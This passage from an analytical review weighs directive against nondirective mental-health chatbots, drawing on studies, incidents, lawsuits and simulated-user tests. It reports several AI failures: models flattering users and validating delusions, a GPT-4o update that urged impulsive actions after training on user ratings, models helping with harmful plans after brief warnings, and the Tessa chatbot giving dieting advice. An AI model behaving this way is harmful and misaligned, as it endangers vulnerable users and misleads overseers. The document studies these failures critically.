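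However, users were more likely than non-users to be married or have a partner, and they reported higher social status. Isolation therefore doesn't fully explain who turns to chatbots. The survey asked people once about their own habits, so it can't show whether chatbots helped them. Its estimates of use range from about 20% in France, Germany and the Netherlands to 59% in the United Kingdom. In Kirk and colleagues' British sample, only 33% had used AI for emotional support or company in the past year, and 4% did so daily. Estimates of how many people are at risk depend heavily on the sample and the question.

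Researchers could test whether heavy chatbot use causes loneliness or is a sign of it by randomly limiting some people's daily time with a chatbot. If it is a cause, people with a limit should become less lonely than those without one. The same trial could give half of each group a directive chatbot and half a nondirective one, to see whether heavy use is more harmful with one style.

### How students responded to a well-being coach

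Conversation records can show whether users defer to a chatbot or keep control. In *Informing Robot Wellbeing Coach Design through Longitudinal Analysis of Human-AI Dialogue*, Shah, Lalwani and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,352 messages between 38 university students and a generative chatbot over one week. The chatbot mixed nondirective and directive styles, asking open questions about the students' goals but also helping them set specific targets and suggesting strategies.

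The researchers coded each student message for signs of control or deference. About 10.5% of messages expressed autonomy, such as a preference or a boundary, and 20.8% showed agency, such as deciding on a next step. Students explicitly accepted a suggestion in 4.9% of messages (roughly 105) and changed or rejected one in 5.8% (roughly 126), so they did not simply do as the chatbot said. One student objected to a deadline by writing, "I don't think I can finish my assignments by 9pm."

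The coding probably makes users look more independent than they were. It counts asking the chatbot for resources and acting on its earlier guidance as agency, but both could equally be signs of reliance. More than half of the messages received none of the codes. A second coder reviewed the first coder's work instead of coding the messages independently, so there is no measure of agreement between coders like the one Baldo and colleagues reported.

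The researchers excluded anyone who scored 15 or more on the PHQ-9, so the study left out the people most at risk. A week is also too short for much dependence to develop. Without a second chatbot for comparison, we can't tell whether students stayed in charge because of the open questions or would have argued with any coach. Still, the logs show that a chatbot can make suggestions without users becoming passive, at least for everyday goals such as exercise and study.

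### "Cognitive atrophy" and the loss of coping skill

Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*, are concerned that chatbots may weaken people's ability to reflect, cope and decide for themselves. They gave clients' messages from 1,576 real counselling conversations to five language models, and trained reviewers scored a sample of the replies. A reply receives a higher score if it gives directive advice, tries to fix the problem, asks closed questions or validates something inaccurately. The overall index runs from 0 to 1 and averages four parts:

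atrophy risk = (dependency-inducing replies + poor empathy + poor response style + risk flags) / 4

All five models scored between 0.52 and 0.61 on single messages. In longer conversations, they asked fewer open questions over time, and directive passages roughly doubled between the first reply and the sixth. A model that first explores a problem may therefore become more directive later, and a test of its first reply would miss this. But the clients in these conversations had been talking to human counsellors, who may also move towards solutions as a session progresses.

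Despite its name, the index measures what models write, not what happens to users, as Badawi and colleagues acknowledge. It assumes that directive advice weakens coping, so a high score can't be evidence that it does. A good CBT reply that taught a useful technique could score badly. The index also measures more than directiveness. On single messages, Llama scored higher than Gemini for dependency-inducing replies (0.86 against 0.81) but lower overall (0.56 against 0.60), because it did better on the other three parts.

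None of these experiments tested whether people had become worse at coping by themselves. The closest measure was self-efficacy, or people's confidence in their ability to handle difficulties, which Akbulut and colleagues measured. It did not differ between their three versions after five days, but all three gave advice. Confidence is also a poor substitute for skill, because people may feel capable because they expect to have the chatbot's help. A better test would have users of each style work through a new problem alone after several months, and have raters who did not know which chatbot each person had used judge how well they managed.

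## Evidence on whose account of the problem prevails

People may cope well without a chatbot and still explain their troubles in terms they took from one, so framing is a separate question from dependence. Framing is harder to study because researchers need to know how users explained their problem beforehand and, ideally, whether that explanation was right. Most of the evidence concerns what models write rather than what users come to believe.

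### When a chatbot calls a thought distorted

CBT chatbots frame problems most openly when they label a thought as a cognitive distortion. These labels are less objective than they sound. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025) uses messages that people had sorted into ten kinds of distortion or none. Where two annotators labelled the same messages, they agreed only 33.7% of the time. Some of their disagreements were probably about which distortion a message contained, not whether it contained one. Even so, two users with the same thought could easily get different explanations of it.

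In Iftikhar and colleagues' comparison of human counsellors with GPT-4, the same thought was sometimes labelled differently. "I will never be enough to find love" was labelled black-and-white thinking in the human counsellor's session and blaming in GPT-4's. One replacement thought was about loving oneself, and the other was about not being defined by a past relationship. "It's too late to study for an exam" was labelled a control fallacy and a "should" statement in the human session, and labelling in GPT-4's. These labels don't show whether it was really too late to study, which depends on the date of the exam.

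The labelling guide in *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026) has a similar problem. It lists "Others are talking about me" as a typical sign that someone is claiming to know other people's thoughts without enough evidence. But a person whose colleagues do gossip about them would write the same words, and a short message seldom includes evidence either way.

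The mistake matters most when the cause lies outside the person. A tenant who has lost a job and writes "I'm going to lose my home" may be right. A chatbot that responds by looking for a more balanced thought treats poverty as a thinking error, and it can do the same with abuse or discrimination. Young and Beck's safeguard is to test a belief without assuming it is false, but this safeguard is weaker here because a chatbot usually has only the user's account as evidence.

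Users may also fail to notice that an account came from the chatbot. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) examined how people experience reframed thoughts that an AI writes for them in the first person. Many participants experienced these as an extension of their own thinking rather than as advice, and one compared the AI to a mirror. They found that this made the reframes easier to absorb, and some said the reframes expressed feelings they could not put into words themselves. This is a benefit when the words fit, but "I am more than my results" is harder to recognise as advice than "You should stop judging yourself by your results".

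### Discrimination and culture

Designers might tell a model to consider the user's social circumstances so that it addresses outside causes of distress, but the model may then replace the cause the user gave with one based on the user's identity. In *CompAIssionate Other* (2026), an audit of how models respond to distressed people of different identities, the models often wrote nearly the same sentences to different people but changed the cause the writer had given. "Financial worries" became "your immigration status". Another writer felt isolated because of one-sided friendships, and the reply attributed this to an expectation that Black people be "strong" or "happy".

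The audit accepts that discrimination causes distress, and that naming it can make people feel understood when it fits their experience. It objects to inferring one person's troubles from an association found across a group. It cites the Cultural Formulation Interview, a set of questions clinicians use to ask patients how they understand their own difficulties. A directive chatbot could easily ask "What do you think is behind this?" before it explains anything.

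Cultural fit raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. In *Steering the Compass*, Wang and colleagues note that CBT has worked for ethnic minorities with a range of problems, but its Western-centred approach may lead to misunderstandings. CBT tends to locate the problem in one person's thoughts and habits. Someone who sees their distress as a family problem, a spiritual problem or a physical illness may find that explanation strange even if the exercises help.

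*An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue* (2026) describes a chatbot for South Africans based on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people are understood through their relationships. The chatbot kept two standard CBT techniques, scheduling activities and restructuring thoughts, but changed how it talked about distress. It avoided clinical terms when users described bodily symptoms and drew on scripture if they brought up their faith. The evaluation involved no real users, so it shows only that a model can write in this way.

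Some evidence suggests that cultural adaptation affects whether people use a chatbot. *AI-Powered Mental Health Chatbots in Africa* (2026), a review, reports that users quickly abandon chatbots that designers have translated but not adapted to the culture. It also describes a chatbot for older people in Thailand that gained trust by using Buddhist principles and traditional idioms. But trust and continued use do not show that users kept their own account of the problem. A chatbot designed on the assumption that every older Thai person wants a Buddhist explanation would repeat the mistake found in the audit. The South African design is safer in this respect because it waits for the user to mention faith.

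### What a nondirective reply leaves out

A nondirective chatbot doesn't tell users what is wrong, but it still chooses which parts of their account to reflect back. Suppose someone writes that they were passed over for promotion, that their partner hardly noticed and that they are sleeping four hours a night. "You feel invisible" is a plausible reflection, but it treats the first two problems as one about recognition and leaves out the lack of sleep. If the next few replies build on the word "invisible", the user may come to see feeling invisible as the theme of their life.

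Truax found that even Rogers responded selectively, and ordinary listeners do too. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025), a philosophy paper, argues that other people help construct the stories we tell about ourselves. Their questions emphasize some parts of an experience and play down others, and their emotional reactions affect how we judge what we did. On this view, every listener influences a person's account. A chatbot differs from a friend mainly in that one model, with the same selective tendencies, responds to millions of people.

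A chatbot can also challenge the user's account too little. In *A Conditional Companion* (2026), people with mental health disorders valued controlling the direction and pace of their conversations with language models. Some said the models helped them understand their own thinking. The researchers warn that conversations led by the user may encourage over-analysis or harmful spirals, and that a model's acceptance never changes. A human therapist, by contrast, sometimes strains the relationship by disagreeing and then repairs it.

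Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found a similar tension in Reddit discussions. Validation and reflective prompts helped make the chatbots supportive, but people disagreed about when validation becomes support for a delusion. In the simulated conversations of *Lost in Delusion* (2026), models that had gradually accepted a user's delusional premises became less likely to respond to signs of danger. Interviews and forum posts can't show how often any of this happens, and people who post about chatbots may have had unusually good or bad experiences.

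### How models and Reddit users answer the same posts

Comparing a model's answer with what people say about the same problem can show how the model frames it. *Recognition Without Authorization* (van Nuenen, 2026) made this comparison for 11,565 posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice. Four inexpensive models from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received the text of each post without instructions. The study compared their answers with the highest-voted substantial comment from another Reddit user.

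The main measure was a leave ratio, which counts words such as "leave" and "divorce" and divides them by the total of those words and words such as "stay", "forgive" and "communicate":

leave ratio = leave words / (leave words + stay words)

| Measure | Top Reddit comments | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Leave ratio, all posts | 0.58 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| Leave ratio, 891 posts that all four models classified as harmful situations | 0.64 | 0.39 on average |
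| Leave ratio, 153 posts where at least 70% of comments favoured leaving | 0.87 | 0.34 to 0.57 |
| Therapeutic terms per 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) | 2.4 | 4.7 to 11.0 |

The models used terms such as "red flag" about as often as people did, so they seem to have detected many of the same problems, but they responded differently. One post described a partner who tracked the writer's location and restricted her friendships. The top comment began "This is textbook abuse. Leave.", while a model's reply asked whether she had tried an open conversation about how his behaviour made her feel.

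In van Nuenen's view, the two responses explain the problem differently. The commenter attributes it to the partner's conduct, which the writer can escape but not fix, while the model attributes it to communication, which makes her partly responsible for improving it. Two of the models were also at least ten times as likely as the commenters to urge people to consider their partner's perspective. Advice in cautious, sympathetic language can therefore impose an account of the problem as firmly as a blunt verdict can.

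This is not a test of nondirective counselling, since the models gave plenty of advice. They recommended conversations, boundaries and couples counselling, but tended not to recommend leaving the relationship.

The study's figures don't quite support its conclusion that the models have a ceiling on how directive they will be, however clear the case. The models seem to have responded to clear cases, but from a much lower starting point than the commenters. Averaged over the four models, the leave ratio rose from about 0.30 on all posts to 0.46 on the 153 posts with the most agreement, about the same proportional increase as the commenters' rise from 0.58 to 0.87. The gap in points between models and commenters had to widen somewhat, because the study selected those posts for how many human comments favoured leaving.

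Reddit is also a poor standard for good advice. Users of this forum upvote certainty, and agreement was most common on posts that fitted a familiar story. For example, controlling behaviour accounted for 28% of the posts with the most agreement but 8% of all posts. More capable models might answer differently. The study reliably shows that these four models had a recognisable framing of their own, but it does not show that the Reddit framing was more accurate.

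In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took 50 posts from a Reddit forum about self-discipline and compared two human comments on each with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. The 161 raters worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, human resources and counselling, and did not know who had written each reply. They preferred both models' replies to the top Reddit comment, by a wider margin when they considered the long-term benefit, and judged the models' replies to be better tailored to the person.

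Presentation probably explains part of GPT-4o's advantage. In a second study, a language model edited the Reddit comments while keeping their message. Raters ranked the edited comments above edited versions of GPT-4o's advice for overall quality, but not for long-term benefit. The edited comments were nearly three times as long as the originals.

These results don't contradict the relationship study, because the posts involved a different kind of question. People who write to a self-discipline forum have already decided they lack discipline, and there is usually no partner whose conduct is in dispute. A good reply mainly has to be clear and practical. The raters judged whether advice was likely to work, but no item measured whether the writer had identified the right problem. Someone who can't get out of bed because they are depressed might receive an excellent morning routine from either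 source. Kumar and colleagues also excluded crises, and nobody followed the advice.

### Distorted beliefs, values and actions

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, looked for such effects in 1.5 million real Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026, *Who's in Charge?*). A language model rated each relevant conversation for three dangers: that the chatbot might distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's values with its own, or take over actions that ought to express the user's values. The researchers called this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user really values or did afterwards.

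| Danger | Typical behaviour by the model | Rated moderate | Rated severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Confirming that the user is under surveillance | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | Declaring a partner "toxic" and saying what the user deserves | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | Writing a complete message for the user to send | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

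These rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study and cover all conversations, many of which were about software. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three dangers, as did about 5% of those about health and wellness.

Distorted beliefs most often came from agreeing with the user, the typical failure of a chatbot that follows the user too closely. Distorted values and actions came mainly from verdicts, advice and scripts, which are failures of a directive style. Neither style has a clear advantage in these figures, because which looks worse depends on the severity threshold. Distorted beliefs were the most common severe problem, and distorted actions were the most common moderate one.

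Users generally asked for the answers they got, with questions such as "what should I do?" or "am I wrong?", and seldom objected to them. Their later reactions depended on the kind of distortion. In about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and many regretted it. They wrote "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who had adopted false beliefs mostly kept believing them, even after ending relationships or losing money.

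Users' ratings followed the same pattern. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three dangers were rated higher than average. Ratings fell below average where users seemed to have acted against their values, but stayed high where they had adopted a false belief. A company that relies on these ratings would therefore learn about some of the bad scripts but hardly any of the false beliefs.

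Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the model's ratings came within one level of a human's, but this is weak validation because the scale had only four levels, so a "moderate" could count as agreement with a "mild". The rating scheme also favours nondirective responses. It cites Rogers for the view that people must discover their own values, and a chatbot scores best on values if it helps users clarify theirs without judging. The scheme treats telling someone "you must leave" as a possible distortion, whereas van Nuenen's study marks models down for not saying it. Neither study could check what was happening in the relationship.

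Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers about 38,000 conversations in which people asked what to do in their own lives, and reports sycophancy in 9% of them and in 25% of those about relationships. One common form was agreeing that the other person was at fault after hearing only the user's side. Sycophancy was twice as common when users pushed back (18% versus 9%). In a test that continued old sycophantic conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor.

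These findings complicate the client-centred rule that a helper should accept corrections, because users have more authority about their own feelings than about other people. If a chatbot says "You sound angry" and the user replies "No, I'm frightened", a nondirective chatbot should accept the correction. If it says the user's partner may have had another reason for what he did and the user insists that he is a narcissist, it should not give that correction the same authority.

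### Experiments that measure a change of explanation

A few experiments have measured whether an AI changes how people explain a difficulty. Cheng and colleagues found that a sycophantic model made people more certain they had been right in a conflict. *NeuroWise* (2026) tested a program for practising conversations with autistic people. Participants rated how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, with statements that placed the burden of communication on the autistic person. Agreement fell by 0.63 points among those who received explanations of what was happening in the conversation and rose by 0.30 among those who practised without them.

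Supplying an explanation can therefore correct a mistaken account as well as impose one, and leaving people to draw their own conclusions can make matters worse. But the program is not therapy. Its designers had decided in advance which explanation was better, whereas a therapist seldom knows which explanation of the problems in a client's marriage is better.

Questionnaires about insight can't show whose account prevailed. *Reframe Your Life Story* (2025), which presents a chatbot for narrative therapy, asks users whether the conversation made them reconsider how they understand themselves. A high score could mean that someone reached a better account or that they accepted the chatbot's. A more useful experiment would ask users of a directive and a nondirective chatbot to write down what they think caused their problem, before the first conversation and again a month after the last. Raters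 could then check whether the new explanations used the chatbot's words. If people with very different problems ended up with the same explanation, that would strongly suggest that the chatbot had imposed it.

### OpenAI's policy on personal decisions

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that ChatGPT should help users think through a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" by asking questions and weighing pros and cons, rather than give them an answer. The company called this "guiding—not deciding" and said the new behaviour for high-stakes personal decisions would arrive soon. It also acknowledged that an update earlier that year had made the model too agreeable.

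The policy is close to what Miller and Rollnick recommend for a choice such as whether to leave a marriage. It limits how much ChatGPT directs the content of the conversation but not the process, since ChatGPT still chooses the questions and usually suggests some of the pros and cons. Listing "he gets on with your family" beside "he reads your messages" implies that the two can be weighed against each other.

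OpenAI later added to the policy. In its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI aims to maximise users' autonomy "to the extent it is safe and feasible". In an update on sensitive conversations, it said that its models should also respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs. A model that follows the policy and these additions can't just reflect whatever the user says. The Reddit comparison doesn't show how well the policy works, because it tested a small OpenAI model without ChatGPT's instructions.

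### When someone may be in danger

Withholding judgement can fail a person who is being abused. One woman in van Nuenen's study wrote that her husband monitored her phone, criticised her friendships and timed her trips to the grocery store. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano replied that it was understandable to feel "frustrated and constrained" and suggested a talk about boundaries and perhaps couples counselling. The top Reddit commenter called this controlling behaviour, told her she did not need his permission to live her life and advised her to plan her exit. People in her position have often already heard that their partner means well, so asking them to see the partner's side can add to the pressure to stay.

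The counterargument is that a chatbot has heard only one side of the story. It can't find out what the writer omitted, check whether she has money and somewhere to go, or see what happens after she follows its advice. Van Nuenen makes the same points about the Reddit commenters. The regretful messages in Anthropic's study also show that confident advice can do harm when it is wrong.

Both arguments are sound, but they concern different judgements. Saying that a reported behaviour is controlling requires much less knowledge than saying what kind of man the husband is or whether his wife should leave this week. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions*, a proposal from a research organisation, recommends that an AI state its disagreement directly, and more readily when the stakes are high, but leave the decision to the user. In this case a chatbot could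 say that timing someone's shopping and reading her phone are forms of control, ask the wife whether she is safe, tell her how to reach a domestic abuse service, and leave her to decide whether to go.

In their study, Sharma and colleagues generally favour Rogers's view of values, but in acute crises they put immediate safety ahead of the user's autonomy. A chatbot that strictly followed Rogers's original rules could not call the husband's behaviour controlling unless his wife had said so first.

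## Case reports and simulated patients on harm

Researchers can't ethically assign people in danger to a chatbot that might make them worse, so evidence about serious harm comes mostly from incidents, lawsuits and tests with simulated users. In one well-documented incident, a chatbot gave dangerous advice. In another, a model agreed with its users too readily.

### Tessa and harm from instruction

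Tessa was a chatbot for preventing eating disorders. Clinical researchers wrote it with funding from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, and the chatbot company Cass ran it. It led women through eight scripted conversations based on Student Bodies, an established CBT programme. The conversations covered subjects such as the ideal of thinness, exercise and bingeing.

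*Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2022) tested this version by randomly assigning 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to Tessa or a waiting list. After six months, concerns about weight and shape had fallen slightly more with Tessa (d = 0.19). Overall eating-disorder symptoms had fallen more with Tessa at three months (d = 0.29), but the difference was no longer significant at six. Depression and anxiety changed about equally in both groups. The odds of still being free of an eating disorder at six months were about twice as high with Tessa (odds ratio 2.13, confidence interval 1.26 to 3.59). The trial suggests that a directive chatbot did some good, although it compared Tessa only with a waiting list.

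Even the scripted version of Tessa sometimes agreed with users when it should not have. For *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders*, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues (2022) read the conversations of 2,409 users. Tessa had stock praise for almost any answer. Asked when they had felt best about their body, one user said it was when they were underweight, and Tessa called it "awesome" that they could recognise a moment of confidence. Another user wrote that they hated their appearance and had no friends, and Tessa told them to keep recognising their great qualities.

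The team replaced most of the praise with neutral statements and used a classifier to detect negative answers. They found only minor errors in the last 26,305 user comments they reviewed. This safeguard took little time, no more than 60 hours of reading over six months, and it worked because corrections to a script last.

In 2022 Cass added a generative AI question-and-answer feature. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people with eating disorders. Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023) reports that Tessa suggested "healthy eating habits" and, when she asked for details, gave her targets for losing weight and restricting calories. NEDA withdrew Tessa on 30 May, less than 24 hours after Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots. NEDA had recently announced that it was closing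 its human helpline.

NEDA and Cass disagree about who was responsible. NEDA's chief executive said the charity was never told about the change and would not have approved it, while Cass's founder said it was part of their contract. The generative feature may not have been the only problem. In October 2022, the head of another eating disorder charity had complained about a message from Tessa advising her to choose healthy snacks over unhealthy ones. Cass's founder attributed that message to the prewritten script, but the psychologist who had led Tessa's development denied that her team wrote it.

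This is a clear case of harmful instruction, because Maxwell had not asked to lose weight. A doctor could safely give many people the same advice, but it can worsen an eating disorder. It was predictable that people with eating disorders would use the chatbot, because it was on an eating disorder charity's website.

The case is weaker evidence against the directive style itself. Tessa was also directive before the change, and the women in the trial did slightly better with it than without it. Clinicians had checked that earlier advice, which was the important difference. Maxwell was also testing the chatbot, so her screenshots show what it wrote but not how many vulnerable people read something similar or what happened to them.

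### The GPT-4o update and harm from agreement

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users reported that it praised almost any idea and, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), supported delusions and destructive plans. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

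OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It acknowledged that the model had flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

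Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy, and it released the update because a small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. Sharma and colleagues later found that ratings of Claude had the same weakness and stayed high even when users had adopted a false belief.

OpenAI confirmed how the model behaved but did not confirm that it had injured anyone, and the update was in general use for only a few days. The model followed users too readily, but it also directed them by urging them to act on impulse. If a user says he is leaving his job tonight, a Rogerian counsellor would reflect how badly he wants to get out, while a sycophantic model might tell him he is brave and draft the resignation letter.

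### Lawsuits over delusions and despair

People suing OpenAI make much more serious claims, and many of their cases concern GPT-4o in general rather than that one update. Florida sued the company in June 2026, and eight more states did so on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms include assisting with suicide or failing to discourage it, giving dangerous medical advice, and encouraging paranoia and delusions. The states also cite the models' sycophancy as evidence that OpenAI was trying to make users dependent.

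Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a July 2026 lawsuit in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October. Two of these plaintiffs allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them psychotic. One had wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and the other had wanted a reliable source of information.

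The third suit concerns Mathias Habib, who died by suicide at 15. His family alleges that ChatGPT, unprompted, led him into philosophical conversations that convinced him life was suffering. If this is accurate, the chatbot gave him a view of life he had not held before, rather than only mirroring his despair. This is closer to the harm Rogers feared from directive helpers.

The boy's father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. That number does not show whether the boy or the chatbot introduced them. To tell whether the chatbot harmed him by agreeing with him or by instructing him, a reader would need the full conversations in order.

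Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* said the families were still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. Their claims remain allegations, and a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers presents one side.

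Medical records provide some evidence from outside the courts. NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) reports that researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients and found cases in which chatbot use seemed to have made an illness worse, mostly by strengthening delusions. They also noted that it may have worsened mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Clinicians have less reason than plaintiffs to blame a company, but they record chatbot use only when they hear about it, and probably more often when it seems to have done harm. It is also hard to tell from a record whether the chatbot strengthened a delusion or a worsening delusion led the patient to use the chatbot more.

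### Tests with simulated users

Simulated users let researchers test several models on the same dangerous situation without putting anyone at risk. Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) ran two such tests in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. In the first, models read descriptions of people with different conditions and answered questions such as whether they would be willing to work closely with the person described. The models showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression.

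In the second test, the models received messages with signs of delusions, suicidal thoughts or other serious symptoms. Some replies encouraged a delusion. Others answered a factual question despite signs that the person asking might be suicidal. Both failures come from giving users what they seem to want, but the second did not involve endorsing a belief. The model should first have asked why the person wanted the information, so even a nondirective reply would have been safer. The models are now old, and newer ones may do better on the same messages.

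Lalwani and Salam (2026), in *The Supportiveness-Safety Tradeoff in LLM Well-Being Agents*, tested whether telling a model to be supportive makes it less safe. They compared three sets of instructions. The first was blank, the second told the model to be supportive, empathetic and friendly, and the third told it to make users feel deeply understood and accepted, strongly validate their feelings and use very warm language. Six models each answered 80 messages under each set, producing 1,440 replies. The messages concerned stress, body image, loneliness and substance use. Each described an unhealthy behaviour and asked for something a safe assistant should not simply agree to.

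Another model, GPT-4o, scored every reply from 0 to 2 on six qualities. The researchers also scored 144 of the replies, and their scores agreed reasonably well with GPT-4o's.

| Average score out of 2 | No instructions | Supportive | Strongly validating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids endorsing or helping with harm | 1.44 | 1.38 | 1.06 |
| Recognises the risk | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.26 |
| Suggests human or professional help | 1.26 | 1.16 | 0.75 |
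| Keeps appropriate limits | 1.44 | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| Shows empathy | 1.69 | 1.85 | 1.84 |
| Offers constructive support | 1.46 | 1.43 | 1.06 |

The moderately supportive instructions made the replies more empathic without significantly reducing safety. The strongly validating instructions reduced safety considerably, and the replies were no more empathic than those produced with the moderate instructions.

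The models were instructed to validate feelings, but in many replies they validated plans as well. One user had gone days without speaking to anyone and wanted encouragement to continue, and in several replies the models praised this as independence or strength. In some replies they explained how to carry out the harmful plan. In others they briefly mentioned the risk, then helped anyway for the rest of the reply. As with the GPT-4o update, agreeing with users made the models more directive, because they helped users do what they had already decided to do.

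Grok, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen became much less safe under the strongly validating instructions, while Claude and MiniMax stayed about as safe. A model's training can therefore matter more than the style its developer asks for.

Lalwani and Salam varied warmth and validation, not directiveness. Their scoring also favours directive replies by awarding points for suggesting professional help or a way to cope. A careful Rogerian reflection would lose those points even if it endorsed nothing harmful. Each test consisted of a single message, whereas the people in the lawsuits describe weeks or months of conversation.

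*New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, describes a larger study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Researchers simulated 810 whole conversations between nine chatbots and users with 30 psychological profiles, which included vulnerabilities such as depression and psychosis. They found that chatbots can reinforce harmful patterns as a conversation develops. This supports the plaintiffs' general claim that chatbots can do so, but not their claims about what happened to particular people.

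### A review of 119 papers on harm

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, *npj Digital Medicine*, August 2026) is the most complete survey of this research. It covers 119 papers and lists 22 types of risk or harm, including privacy violations, false information, sycophancy, emotional dependence and the sudden loss of a chatbot that someone relies on. The 22 types come only from the 32 papers that contained argument rather than data.

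These papers raised harm from instruction and harm from agreement equally often. Nine mentioned inappropriate or harmful replies, including bad advice, and nine mentioned sycophancy. Data security came up most often, in 13 papers. These counts reflect researchers' concerns and don't measure how often each problem harms users.

Diel and colleagues write that it is unclear how often false information, bias and sycophancy occur in mental health conversations, or how these problems affect users. Of the 29 empirical papers on using chatbots for mental health support, 18 tested replies to invented messages, and only two examined conversations with patients. Tests with invented messages show what a model can write, but not whether a real user would follow a bad reply, argue with it or ignore it.

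The evidence on psychosis is weaker still, since six of the seven papers on it were conceptual. In the seventh, models received increasingly delusional messages and were more likely to reinforce a delusion when the user only hinted at it. This is a problem for safeguards that look for explicit statements and for nondirective chatbots, which work mainly with what the user has hinted at.

The review looked only for harm, so it can't show whether chatbots do more harm than good. It also included papers that had not been peer reviewed, and it did not rate their quality. The reviewers at first agreed only moderately on which papers to include (kappa 0.44).

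### Why a crisis calls for direction

A nondirective helper relies on clients having time to work things out and a chance to change their minds later. Someone at immediate risk of suicide may have neither. Accurately reflecting their hopelessness may make them feel understood, but it doesn't reveal how much danger they are in or bring anyone to help. Even a counsellor who normally gives no advice should therefore ask directly about suicidal thoughts and help the person reach someone who can keep them safe.

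In its 2022 guideline on self-harm, NICE, the body that sets clinical guidance in England, tells clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide. It suggests that they consider writing a safety plan with the person, covering warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and how to make the surroundings safer. The clinician mostly directs the process, by bringing up the subject and proposing the plan, while the person supplies much of its content.

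A chatbot can also be directive in a crisis without giving a lot of advice. Good crisis support begins with listening and calming the person, according to Fonseca and colleagues, who found that all four models they tested offered solutions before exploring the situation. A chatbot might acknowledge the pain in one sentence, ask in the next whether the user is thinking of suicide, and then focus on connecting them with another person. Long lists of coping strategies or repeated reflections would be poor substitutes for that contact.

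The chatbots that Scholich and colleagues studied became less directive with a suicidal user, but chatbots may be better at the simplest part of the task, pointing the user to help. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, ChatGPT and Gemini respond quickly when users disclose distress and share reliable resources. One of its panellists said that a chatbot's job is to establish a relationship between the distressed person and another human being. Diel and colleagues likewise found that models usually gave adequate safety information in response to messages about suicide, but misjudged the severity of some cases.

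Some American states have begun to require this kind of referral. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and directing users to crisis services. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, forbids operators to offer a companion chatbot without a procedure for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm and for referring users who express such thoughts to a crisis service. In August 2025, Illinois instead prohibited the use of AI to provide therapy, although licensed professionals may still use it for administrative work.

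The New York and California laws set a minimum for every chatbot they cover, whatever its style. A strictly Rogerian companion that reflected suicidal thoughts and offered no referral would break them. The laws are less specific about the rest of the conversation, so a chatbot could display a helpline number and then go back to agreeing that nobody would miss the user. Some replies in Lalwani and Salam's test similarly gave a brief warning before helping with the harmful plan. The laws also don't require anyone to monitor conversations, as staff did in the Therabot trial.

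### From single cases to rates

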